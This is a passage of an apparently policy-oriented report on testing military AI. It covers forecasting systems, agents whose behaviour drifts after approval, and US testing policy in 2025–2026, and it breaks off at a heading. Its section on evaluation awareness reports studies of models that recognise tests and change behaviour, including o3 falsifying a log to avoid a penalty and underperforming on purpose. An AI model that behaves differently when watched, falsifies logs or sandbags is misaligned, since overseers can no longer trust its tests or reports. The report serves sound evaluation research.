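Colonel Thomas Spahr, who had served in the intelligence headquarters in Kabul, wrote in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters* in 2024 that the system was about 70 percent accurate by October 2020, similar to human analysts but much faster. According to The Economist, this meant that when the system gave an attack its highest probability, 80 to 90 percent, an attack followed 70 percent of the time. That precision is useful, but the system's highest probabilities were somewhat too high, and the 70 percent figure leaves out attacks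 that came without a warning.

The figure also comes from the military that built and used the system, and it may count as false alarms some warnings that helped deter an attack. The American withdrawal in August 2021 ended the trial before anyone could build a long record.

### AI forecasters in 2026

ICEWS and Raven Sentry each forecast a few kinds of event. Systems built on language models can take almost any question, search the news and give a probability, and they have improved quickly. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said humans still forecast better than AI, but projected that AI would overtake its general community by April and its selected professionals by mid-2027.

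In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the best performers in tournaments like Tetlock's. On 5 September, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

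The claim of parity is open to challenge. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for the gap since then becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those forecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better, and rarely updated their answers. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the argument. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should help to settle the question.

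Good Judgment also suspects that the AI systems rely on other people's forecasts. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. In an earlier analysis by the institute, GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, finds that by 11 August none of 527 entrants had reliably beaten those prices. The entrants include the superforecasters' median forecast, so the result isn't a reason to prefer humans. But it matters for the escalation adviser, because traders don't see secret intelligence, and a crisis that the public hasn't heard of has no market. The adviser's staff should test it without giving it market prices.

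These scores also reflect skill at subjects other than geopolitics. ForecastBench draws some questions from ACLED, a database of armed conflict, but according to Epoch AI it also uses economic and financial databases. The Metaculus Cup included questions about the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. A system could do well overall and still be mediocre at forecasting ceasefires and mobilisations, so an army would need separate scores for those questions.

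### Past crises that the model has read about

Back-testing, or scoring a system on past events, gives evaluators hundreds of cases at once, but a language model has probably read how they ended. If evaluators ask for the chance that the Cuban missile crisis will lead to nuclear war, a low answer may reflect memory rather than judgement. Changing the names may not help if the description still includes the missiles, the island and the blockade. A model that can search the web may also find a page updated after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives such leaks as a reason to distrust studies that claim AI has beaten superforecasters on questions already resolved.

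The best remedy is to ask about events that haven't happened yet, as ForecastBench and Metaculus do. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) similarly tests models on a conflict that began after their training ended. Both methods prevent models from answering from memory, but new conflicts are few, and evaluators have to wait for the outcomes. A government could add cases from its own classified files, such as a confrontation at sea that both sides kept quiet, provided the developer has never had them.

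Back-tests are still useful for improving a system. Some AI forecasting companies give their software a snapshot of old data, rerun the same questions with different instructions and keep the instructions that work best. They then have the same problem as the Duke team and need fresh questions for the final test.

### From ordinary questions to a nuclear crisis

The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the benchmark's resolved questions skew towards its shortest horizons. These short horizons matter less for the adviser, which covers only the next two weeks, than for software for planning a decade of arms purchases. The larger problem is that most short-term questions concern routine events with long records, unlike a nuclear crisis.

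Evaluators can choose questions that get steadily closer to the intended use. They might start with the size of a military exercise, then ask about exchanges of fire across a border, and finish with ultimatums between armed rivals. If the adviser beats a simple rule on exercises but not on ultimatums, the staff using it shouldn't trust it in a more serious crisis. Beating the rule at every stage would strengthen the case for trusting it in a nuclear crisis, though that would still be an extrapolation.

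Even the right question may arise too seldom. Say the adviser puts the risk of war at 2 percent a year when it is really 4 percent. Evaluators want an 80 percent chance of detecting the error and accept a 5 percent risk of rejecting the 2 percent figure if it is correct. With the usual normal approximation, they need

n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) / (0.04 − 0.02)]² ≈ 390

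independent country-years. Thirty countries would supply that many in 13 years if their risks were unrelated. But one regional war can involve several countries. With a correlation of just 0.1 between countries in the same year, the 13 years become about 51.

A common remedy is to score forecasts of events that often precede war, such as mobilisations, because they are more frequent than wars. A few years may then be enough to show whether the adviser overestimates or underestimates how likely these events are. But how often a mobilisation leads to war remains uncertain.

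### From forecasts to advice

Ministers want to know what to do, as well as what will happen. Gleditsch (2022), in *One without the Other?*, argues that recommending a policy implies a prediction about its consequences. Evaluators can therefore ask the adviser for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of escalation if the government mobilises and the chance if it doesn't. They can score only the forecast whose condition comes true, but over many crises they can build a record for both kinds.

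AI systems may be worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test by the Forecasting Research Institute. The test was about a year old when the institute's experts discussed the results with Astral Codex Ten. They expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new test.

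A good record on conditional forecasts can still mislead a minister. In this invented set of 100 crises, mobilising always lowers the risk, but governments mobilise mostly when the danger is already high:

| | Government mobilised | Government did not mobilise |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous crises | 16 of 40 escalated (40%) | 6 of 10 escalated (60%) |
| Mild crises | 1 of 10 escalated (10%) | 6 of 40 escalated (15%) |
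| All crises | 17 of 50 escalated (34%) | 12 of 50 escalated (24%) |

An adviser that estimated the risk at 34 percent with mobilisation and 24 percent without it would be perfectly calibrated, but a minister who chose the option with the lower estimate would keep the troops at home and raise the risk. Estimating the risk separately for dangerous and mild crises fixes the problem here, but in a real crisis the staff may not know which features to separate crises by.

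The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study this. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcomes differ. This lets them test whether an AI system distinguishes the effects of a decision from the circumstances in which players usually make it, but not whether the system understands a particular rival government.

Splitting advice into parts lets evaluators test more of it. The adviser's 30 percent might combine a 60 percent chance that the rival's forces will be ready to attack within two weeks and a 50 percent chance that its leaders will order an attack if the forces are ready. Evaluators can score estimates of readiness on dozens of exercises and deployments, but they have far fewer cases for scoring estimates of whether leaders will order an attack. If the 60 percent is sound but the chance of an order could be anywhere from 10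 to 90 percent, the risk of attack is between 6 and 54 percent.

Combining the parts can introduce further errors. The Duke team calculated the chance of any crisis in a country by treating its five kinds of crisis as independent. On that assumption, five risks of 25 percent give a 76 percent chance of at least one crisis, but if the same event would set off all five, the correct figure is 25 percent. The team's combined forecasts were generally too high. Evaluators therefore need to score the combined forecast too wherever they have outcomes, and to show ministers which parts of the adviser's estimate have been tested against outcomes.

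## Systems that change after testing or recognise a test

A forecasting record describes only the version of the adviser that made the forecasts. Suppose the escalation adviser has answered 300 questions about mobilisations and ceasefires with a good Brier score, and its developer then replaces its language model with a newer one. The 300 answers show how well the old version forecast, but the new one may do better or worse. Field trials, simulations and expert reviews all have this limit, because anyone relying on their results must assume that the system in use is the one that was tested.

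Developers replace language models every few months, and a US rule aims to bring new ones into military use quickly. Behaviour can change a lot between versions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in real ChatGPT conversations, such as deceiving a user about the model's use of tools. Between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of 11 of them rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

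An AI agent's behaviour can change without a new version being released. An agent is a language model plus software that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through a task in many steps. If it keeps its notes, what it read on Monday can affect what it does on Friday. It may also choose which databases or sensors to consult, so testers can't fix its inputs in advance. Each step depends on the one before, so two runs from the same starting point can produce different plans.

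Combining several agents can also create faults that none of them has alone. Richard and colleagues describe a planning system in which one agent works out supplies, another plans strikes and a third plans intelligence collection. Each plan may be sound but assume a different timetable, and the conflict appears only when the system combines them. They also cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time by using two models together, but less than 3 percent of the time from either model alone.

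The drone recogniser is much simpler. Unless engineers update its software, it will process the same picture the same way in June as in January, even if the enemy changes its decoys.

### Eight assumptions behind military testing

Richard and colleagues screened 26 public documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, to find the assumptions behind established testing. They extracted 240 practices, including test methods, measures and required procedures, and identified eight assumptions, grouped into four clusters.

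| Cluster | What testers assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each | It devises new actions |
| Specifiability | They can specify the inputs when they design the test | It picks its own sources |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and platforms stays representative | It gains new ones in service |
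| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Early differences and memory carry forward |
| Stability | Evidence stays good until someone declares a change | Memory changes behaviour without a new version |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | It reorders priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents feed each other unpredictable text |
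| Supervisability | An operator can understand the system and step in | It acts too fast, or changes too much, to follow |

The study, published in August 2026, concludes that agents weaken all eight. The argument is the weakest part of the assurance case. The claim may still be clear and the test logs accurate, but the results may no longer apply to the system in service if the agent has since acquired new memories, sources or tasks.

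The reasoning is persuasive, but the study is a preprint and its authors did not test any agents. They inferred the problems from descriptions of agents and test methods. Their dataset of 240 practices is available only on request, so readers can't easily check how the practices were chosen and classified. The authors also acknowledge that classified programmes may have solved some of these problems, and that public documents leave out much of what testers do informally.

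The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* calls fixed configurations for testing "a thing of the past" and says that testing must continue after fielding. It adds that there is no formally approved policy on developmental testing of AI yet.

### A ship's picture after ten days at sea

One of the study's five invented scenarios shows how evidence can go out of date unnoticed. An agent maintains a shared map of the vessels and aircraft around a naval task group. It combines reports from radar, patrol aircraft, acoustic sensors and allies, and decides which sources to ask for more information. When the watch changes, the new officer inherits the map, but the agent stores its inferences alongside the observations without marking which is which.

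Suppose radar picks up a slow vessel near a fishing fleet at three in the morning. The agent infers that it is a fishing boat and labels it as one. The officer who takes over at four sees the label but can't tell from it that no one has looked at the vessel. Because the map no longer has a gap there, the agent sends the patrol aircraft elsewhere. If the label is wrong, the agent has stopped collecting the evidence that would correct it.

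A test that lasts one watch would hardly detect the problem. Suppose that during each four-hour watch the agent mislabels 1 percent of the vessels that were correctly labelled before, and nobody corrects the errors. After one watch, 99 percent of the labels are right, but after ten days, or 60 watches, only about 55 percent (0.99⁶⁰) are. The software has not changed, so a rule that requires new tests after a declared change would not apply. Richard and colleagues call this case "Nothing to declare".

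Testers could start some trials with ten days of memory and others with none, and compare the results. They could also change one stored label and see what the agent does next. The developer could attach a source and time to every label so officers can tell an observation from a guess. Wiping the memory at the end of each watch would restore the conditions of the original test, but the navy bought the system partly to carry knowledge from one watch to the next.

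### Claims that testers can still support

Richard and colleagues find that the public record doesn't support broad claims about how a whole agentic system will behave. They think testers could support four narrower kinds of claim if the methods mature.

Testers can limit their claims about a system to a stated role and set of conditions. For the naval agent, the claim might cover only tracking surface vessels on peacetime patrols with no more than two days of memory. The idea comes partly from automated driving, where engineers specify the roads, weather and speeds a car can handle. Wartime conditions are harder to specify because an enemy will try to push the system outside the conditions it was tested in.

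A claim can cover the steps an agent takes as well as its final answer. If the escalation adviser reaches a sensible 30 percent by relying on a forged press statement, its answer looks fine but its method is unsound. Reviewing every step takes a lot of expert time, and AI graders are a risky substitute. According to research that Richard and colleagues cite, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions can raise a grader's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent.

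A separate program can block some actions. For instance, it might stop the naval agent from redirecting a patrol aircraft without an officer's approval. Testers can check a precise rule like this without predicting everything the agent might propose, but they can't do the same for an instruction such as "keep the task group safe".

Finally, testers can measure how much results vary when the same system repeats the same task. Suppose the adviser's estimates for one crisis file average 30 percent, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. A minister who knows this spread can tell that the difference between 26 percent on one run and 34 on the next means little. Developers need this information too. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs.

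The study doesn't propose claims about how well people can supervise these systems. Such claims would require testing operators and systems together. This gap is important because governments often promise human oversight.

### Monitoring, baselines and expiry

The Department of Defense's 2024 manual calls for data monitoring, and Richard and colleagues also want monitoring of the agent's behaviour, such as which tools it uses and in what order. In *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a 2025 briefing on the department's guidebook, Jordan and Sparrow also expect fielded AI systems to need monitoring and regression testing, which means rerunning earlier tests to see whether anything has got worse.

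One proposal is to keep a frozen twin, a copy of the system with the model, settings and memory it had when officials approved it. Operators would periodically give the same recent inputs to the twin and the fielded system and compare the results. The adviser's standard deviation is 6 points, so a 5-point difference on one file could easily be due to chance. If the runs are independent, an average difference of 5 points over 25 files would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand.

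The comparison would show that the adviser had changed, but not whether it had got worse. It may have learned since the copy was made that the rival holds a large exercise every spring, or a recent false alarm may still be raising all its estimates. Someone has to read the logs, find what caused the difference and decide whether to keep the change. The fixed copy is useful even if the operators have an automatic monitor, because a monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour can miss a slow decline.

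Richard and colleagues also propose setting conditions under which test evidence expires, though not a number of days, and naming who is responsible for the uncertainty that remains. A navy could decide that its approval of the map agent lapses if someone changes the model or connects a new sensor, if the agent's memory grows older than any the testers tried, or if the agent and its twin differ by more than an agreed amount. Officials could also approve a limited range of updates in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for some medical devices.

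Setting the thresholds for retesting is difficult, and Richard and colleagues call it a primary unresolved issue. If every small change triggers new tests, the agent will be awaiting approval for much of its service life, but if only large changes do, crews may rely for months on evidence that no longer applies.

### How often models recognise tests

Even a system that hasn't changed may behave differently in a test than in use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers look for it by asking the model, reading the reasoning it writes before answering, or examining its internal activity, and the results vary widely.

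In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues asked 12 language models to judge whether records of AI conversations and tasks came from tests or real use. They used 413 records from tests and 333 from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were also better at telling tests from real use.

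These scores probably overstate how often models recognise tests unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly. The style of the records also affected the answers. For records of real use, the identity of the model that wrote them accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in how test-like other models rated them.

Models sometimes remark, unprompted, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. They also cite a report by Anthropic, which developed the Claude models, that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 percent over its training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) describe a similar rise in OpenAI's o3. The share of alignment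 tests in which o3 said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during a stage of training that included no alignment training.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a pattern in the internal activity of six open models that separated test questions from ordinary chats, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point in each model. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign that it had recognised a test. The pattern may partly reflect differences in subject and style, since the chats came from ordinary users and the test questions from standard benchmarks. Even so, the absence of such signs in a model's answers is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised a test.

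### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Recognising a test matters mainly if it changes how a model behaves. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal signals of test awareness and its safety-related behaviour changed. In the post by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI reports that o3's remarks about tests affected how often it misbehaved, but more reasoning about oversight did not reliably go with better behaviour. In one test, o3 could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between the end of that training stage and release, the share of runs with reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. In another test, which gave o3 a reason to underperform deliberately, such reasoning rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent and misbehaviour rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent.

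The experiment closest to military advice is in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*. Maxim Chupilkin of Oxford asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to order a war. He varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military casualties, and economic cost. Half of the 12,800 prompts began with an extra sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

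That sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and the average fell for every model. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12 when it was included. This was mostly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. There was little evidence that they generally gave more weight to civilian casualties.

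The effect is large and consistent, but the study wasn't preregistered, and the words "human values" in the sentence that revealed the test also hinted at the answer the tester might want. Since Chupilkin told the models about the test, his results don't show how often they would have noticed it themselves, or what they would then have done.

All of this evidence comes from studies of general-purpose language models, not military systems. No public study appears to have shown a military system recognising a test and behaving differently as a result. The evidence is still a reason to check systems built on similar models, including the escalation adviser, for this behaviour.

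### Invented wars and live feeds

An invented crisis gives a model many clues that it is in a test. The countries may have made-up names, or real countries may be fighting over an incident that never happened. The briefing is short, nearly every fact in it matters, and it ends with a request for one choice from a list. A crisis staff's real feed contains duplicate reports, broken links, weather bulletins and long stretches in which nothing happens. One question Li and colleagues used was whether an exchange seemed to have arisen naturally or to have been planned in advance, and an invented war would often look planned.

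Evaluation awareness would therefore weaken simulation the most, and strategic systems depend on simulation for crises nobody can stage. It would affect a field trial of the drone recogniser much less, because the recogniser doesn't reason about why someone is flying the drone. The recogniser may still do better on a range because the launchers are easier to see there. Evaluation awareness may also affect expert review indirectly, because reviewers can't tell from a cautious plan whether the model would have written the same one in a real crisis.

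A war game could make an AI adviser look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Chupilkin's models became less willing to fight when told of a test, but Li and colleagues point out that a model might also behave badly because it detects that a simulation has no real consequences. Evaluators therefore can't correct for this by assuming that models are always more aggressive in real use.

They can, however, measure how sensitive a model is to the setting. Chupilkin recommends comparing its answers when the test is obvious and when it is less so. The escalation adviser's staff could run 50 crisis files with the heading "exercise" and again without it. If the average estimate falls from 30 to 20 percent with the heading, openly labelled exercises don't reliably show what the adviser would say otherwise. If it stays at 30, the staff have ruled out a large effect from that one clue, though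 the adviser may respond to others. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

### Fixed versions and replayed data

Armed forces don't have to let their systems change after testing. If an army keeps the drone recogniser's software fixed, the test flights remain good evidence of how it performs in the conditions they covered. When engineers change something, they need to repeat only the tests whose results the change could affect. A new map display shouldn't require more flights past launchers, but a new camera probably would.

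Fixing a system's version after testing works well for the recogniser but less well for the adviser. Chupilkin warns that companies can change the models they host without notice, so a ministry would need its own copy or a contract that guarantees a fixed version. It would then miss later improvements and still have to decide what to do about the adviser's memory. Fixing the version also doesn't prevent a model from behaving differently when it recognises a test.

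Tests built from real operational data address that problem more directly. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message and had new models write the next reply. The models treated these replays as tests about as rarely as they did real conversations, and far less often than they did traditional evaluations.

The replays also helped to predict how a new model would behave after release. Where a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, they predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But their estimates of GPT-5.4's actual rates were closer than assuming no change from the previous model in only 11 of 20 categories. For one kind of misbehaviour, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real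 figure was 35.2. The team traced most of its largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real service, particularly in how tools worked.

A ministry could do the same with its crisis staff's files from the past year. A new version of the adviser would read each file up to a certain hour and write the next estimate. The staff could then compare that estimate with the old version's and with what happened. If the adviser asked for a satellite picture that nobody had taken, the staff would have to refuse the request or invent a picture, and either could affect the result.

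Staff testing an AI adviser on a nuclear crisis would have to invent the crisis. They could insert a few invented reports into a real day's message traffic, which might be harder to recognise as a test than a wholly fictional war. Before relying on the results, they should mix the altered files with unaltered ones and ask the model to identify the altered ones.

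## Combining the methods and deciding when the evidence is enough

Most military testing mixes methods in some way. A crisis file that combines real message traffic with invented reports, for example, is partly live data and partly simulation. The drone recogniser's testers might simulate a million flights, fly a few dozen, and ask imagery analysts about the ones that went wrong. They then have to decide how much each result should count and when to stop testing.

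| | Field trial | Simulation | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per case | Thousands of dollars for a drone flight, hundreds of millions for a missile intercept | Very low per run, after an expensive build | Minutes or hours of an expert's time |
| Number of cases | Usually tens or hundreds | Up to millions | Usually tens or hundreds |
| Realism | Real equipment and weather, imitation enemy | Only what the designers modelled | Depends on what the experts see and know |
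| Range of conditions | Whatever the site, season and safety rules allow | Anything the designers can describe | Anything the experts can discuss |
| Repeatability | Approximate, because weather and crews vary | High, though language models may vary between runs | Low, because experts often disagree |
| Secrecy | Outsiders may watch or record signals | Easy to protect | Needs experts with security clearance |
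| Delay | Weeks or months to arrange | Hours to run, sometimes years to build | Days or weeks |
| What it leaves unknown | Results in other places and against a real enemy | Whether the model matches reality | Whether the experts are right |

The low price of a simulated run can mislead because it leaves out the cost of the simulator. If the drone simulator costs $10 million to build and validate, the same money would buy 2,000 real flights at $5,000 each. An army that needs only 500 flights, all in conditions it can arrange, should fly them. The simulator makes sense if the army needs many thousands of cases, expects to reuse it for later software, or wants to study conditions it can't create on a range.

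### Simulate widely, then fly where the simulator is uncertain

Testers usually begin with simulation and use the results to choose their live tests. For the drone, they could simulate each of the 162 combinations of field conditions 1,000 times. They don't know exactly how well netting hides a launcher from the camera, so they would repeat the runs with several plausible estimates.

The simulator's plausible settings might all give success rates within 3 percentage points of each other for launchers on open ground in daylight, but rates from 55 to 90 percent for launchers under netting in snow at dusk. The testers would learn much more from live flights in the second set of conditions, so they make 20 flights there, and the crews find 14 launchers. If the true rate were 90 percent, crews would find 14 or fewer only about 1 percent of the time. If it were 55 percent, they would find 14 or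 more about 13 percent of the time. The testers can therefore discard the most optimistic setting but not the most pessimistic one. They correct the simulator, run it again and look for the next combination of conditions where the plausible settings give widely different rates.

Testers should also make some flights in conditions where all the simulator settings predict the same result, because every version of the simulator may contain the same mistake. They need to set other flights aside for checking the corrected simulator. Expert review helps before the runs, when experienced crews can say which settings are plausible, and after a flight goes wrong, when analysts can look for the cause.

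Pentagon policy doesn't consistently require testers to work this way. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* summarises a GAO review that compared the department's rules with the practice of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. These companies involve testers early, test in repeated rounds, use digital copies of the product and ask users for feedback throughout. The department's rules for software and urgent purchases include some of these practices, but few are in its rules for the programmes that take most of the weapons budget. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations.

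### One estimate from two kinds of data

Suppose simulated crews find a launcher on 980 of 1,000 runs, and real crews find one on 17 of 20 flights in the same conditions. Testers can combine these results with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior, a description of what they believed before they saw any data. A uniform prior treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. If each simulated run counts as a fraction *w* of a live flight, the mean estimate of the success rate is

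(1 + 17 + 980*w*) / (2 + 20 + 1,000*w*)

The extra 1 and 2 come from the prior. The choice of *w* makes a large difference:

| Weight of a simulated run | Mean success rate | 95% range | Chance that the true rate is above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (live data only) | 0.82 | 64–95% | 15% |
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 79–97% | About 50% |
| 1 (all data count equally) | 0.98 | 96.6–98.5% | Over 99.9% |

An army that requires a 90 percent success rate would probably reject the drone on the live data alone, but accept it with full confidence if simulated runs counted as much as live ones. If simulated runs were weighted at 2 percent, the estimated chance that the drone meets the requirement would be about 50 percent. The formula doesn't determine which weight is right. To choose one, testers need to know how far the simulator's success rates have been from live ones in similar conditions.

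At a weight of 2 percent, the 1,000 runs count as 20 flights. A success rate measured over 20 flights has a standard error of about 7 percentage points if the true rate is 90 percent. The weight is therefore reasonable if earlier comparisons showed that the simulator was typically wrong by about 7 points, after allowing for chance in the live results. The same weight would be too high for a million runs, which would count as 20,000 flights even though the simulator's errors hadn't changed. Testers should decide how many flights the simulator runs should count as in total, and lower the weight per run as they add runs.

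In this example, they should also hesitate to average the two results. If the simulator's 98 percent were right, real crews would find 17 or fewer launchers in 20 flights only about 0.7 percent of the time. The simulator probably has an error, and finding it would be more useful than compromising between 82 and 98 percent.

The escalation adviser's staff can use the same method for some of its forecasts. They could compare its results on simulated and real mobilisations and use the difference to choose a weight for the simulated results. They can't do this when estimating how often it gives sound advice in a nuclear crisis, because there are no live outcomes to compare. Suppose a panel approves its advice in 980 of 1,000 simulated crises. If the simulated runs get zero weight, the mean estimate is 0.50, which comes entirely from the prior. The estimate rises to 0.94 at a weight of 2 percent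 and 0.98 at full weight.

The staff cannot use a live comparison to choose between these estimates, so the weight they give each one depends on opinion. They could reuse the weight they worked out for mobilisations, but only by assuming that the simulator represents leaders facing nuclear war as well as it represents troop trains. Experts can argue about that assumption, and their opinion would then affect the answer far more than another thousand simulator runs.

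### When another test is worth its price

A test is worth paying for if one of its possible results would change the decision and the better decision is worth more than the test and the delay cost. In an invented example, an army thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the recogniser works well enough in snow. Fielding it would gain $50 million if it does and lose $80 million if it doesn't, mainly through missed launchers and wasted munitions. The expected gain from fielding it now is $11 million (0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 80).

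The army could first fly a series of 20 winter trials. A good recogniser would pass 90 percent of the time and a bad one 20 percent. If the army fields the recogniser only after a pass, the expected gain rises to $26.7 million (0.7 × 0.9 × 50 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 80). The series is therefore worth $15.7 million before its costs. The army should fly the trials because that exceeds the $100,000 cost of the flights and the $2 million that a month's delay might cost.

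If the recogniser passes, the chance that it is good enough rises to 91 percent. A second series of the same kind would add only about $1 million to the expected gain, less than another month's delay would cost, so the army should stop testing and field the recogniser.

The answer depends on how the recogniser is used. If its marks released munitions without an analyst's check, a bad recogniser might cost $800 million. One pass would then not justify fielding it, and a second series would be worth about $27 million. These sums depend on rough guesses, and some people will object to putting a price on deaths, but an official who skips a test has made a similar judgement, usually without writing it down.

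The escalation adviser shows how a cheap test can be worthless. This example uses the same 70 percent chance that the adviser is good and the same gains and losses as the first. It also assumes that a good adviser would pass a certain war game 80 percent of the time and a bad one 75 percent, though nobody knows the real rates. A pass would raise the chance that the adviser is good to 71 percent, and a failure would lower it to 65 percent. Either way, the government would still gain on average by fielding the adviser, so the game would be worth nothing even if it were free.

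### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

Someone also has to check that the people who want a system haven't weighted the evidence in its favour or skipped a difficult test. In the United States, this is largely the job of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees the tests that the military services run.

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink from 94 people, 82 of them civilians, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). He also ordered contractor support to end within seven days, though the office's leaders could ask to keep some contractors (The Washington Times, 2025).

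In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth cited an internal review as his reason for the reorganization. It had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the department from fielding the best systems quickly. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

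That is a little more than the price of the 2017 missile intercept test. If the office was repeating work that the services' own testers had done well, the cuts would save money and time with little loss. GAO found in June 2026 that the cuts had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The saving is also easier to measure than the loss, because a fault that an overworked official misses may not appear until a war.

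### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January. He told the department's chief AI office to work with vendors so that the latest models could be deployed within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. The under secretary for research and engineering was to run a monthly Barrier Removal Board that could waive non-statutory requirements. In a speech quoted by Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as operational risks.

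The board can waive departmental rules, which probably include much of the 2024 manual on testing AI, but not the law that requires major programmes to undergo a realistic operational test. Testing requirements are therefore harder to waive for a drone bought as part of a major programme than for an adviser built on a commercial language model, although the adviser is much harder to test.

Thirty days is also little time to test the adviser, which forecasts two weeks ahead. Only questions asked in roughly the first two weeks after a model's release would have answers by the deadline. Staff could run regression tests and replay old crisis files more quickly, but the new model's training data may include the outcomes of the public ones.

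The strategy also calls for measures of speed, use and "mission impact", and the department plans to base future funding largely on use and impact. Impact could include outcomes such as launchers correctly found, but use, like operators' approval of Maven's suggestions, is a poor substitute for accuracy. The strategy includes a project called Ender's Foundry to build better AI-enabled simulations and connect them to development and operations. This could help with the cycle of simulation and correction if the department also collects live data.

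### NSPM-11

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It replaces a Biden administration memorandum and has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

The text partly supports that reading, since it calls for the most advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay". But it also requires rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. The recogniser that failed in winter would not meet that standard.

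One provision requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If agencies enforce this, the escalation adviser's staff won't discover after a crisis that the vendor had replaced the tested model. They will still have to decide which updates to accept, and the pressure to use new models gives them a reason to accept updates quickly.

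The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. The White House would review these before publication "where appropriate", so some may remain secret. Officials had to draw up a plan for computing resources that should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

War on the Rocks complained that the memorandum didn't name an office responsible for assurance or direct funding for that work. The memorandum does assign officials, including the director of the National Security Agency, to write test methods, but it doesn't specify who will run the tests or pay for the testers. War on the Rocks also attributes a one-month deadline for new models to the memorandum, but that deadline comes from the January strategy and doesn't appear in the memorandum's public text.

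### The 2026 defence act and Mystic Depot

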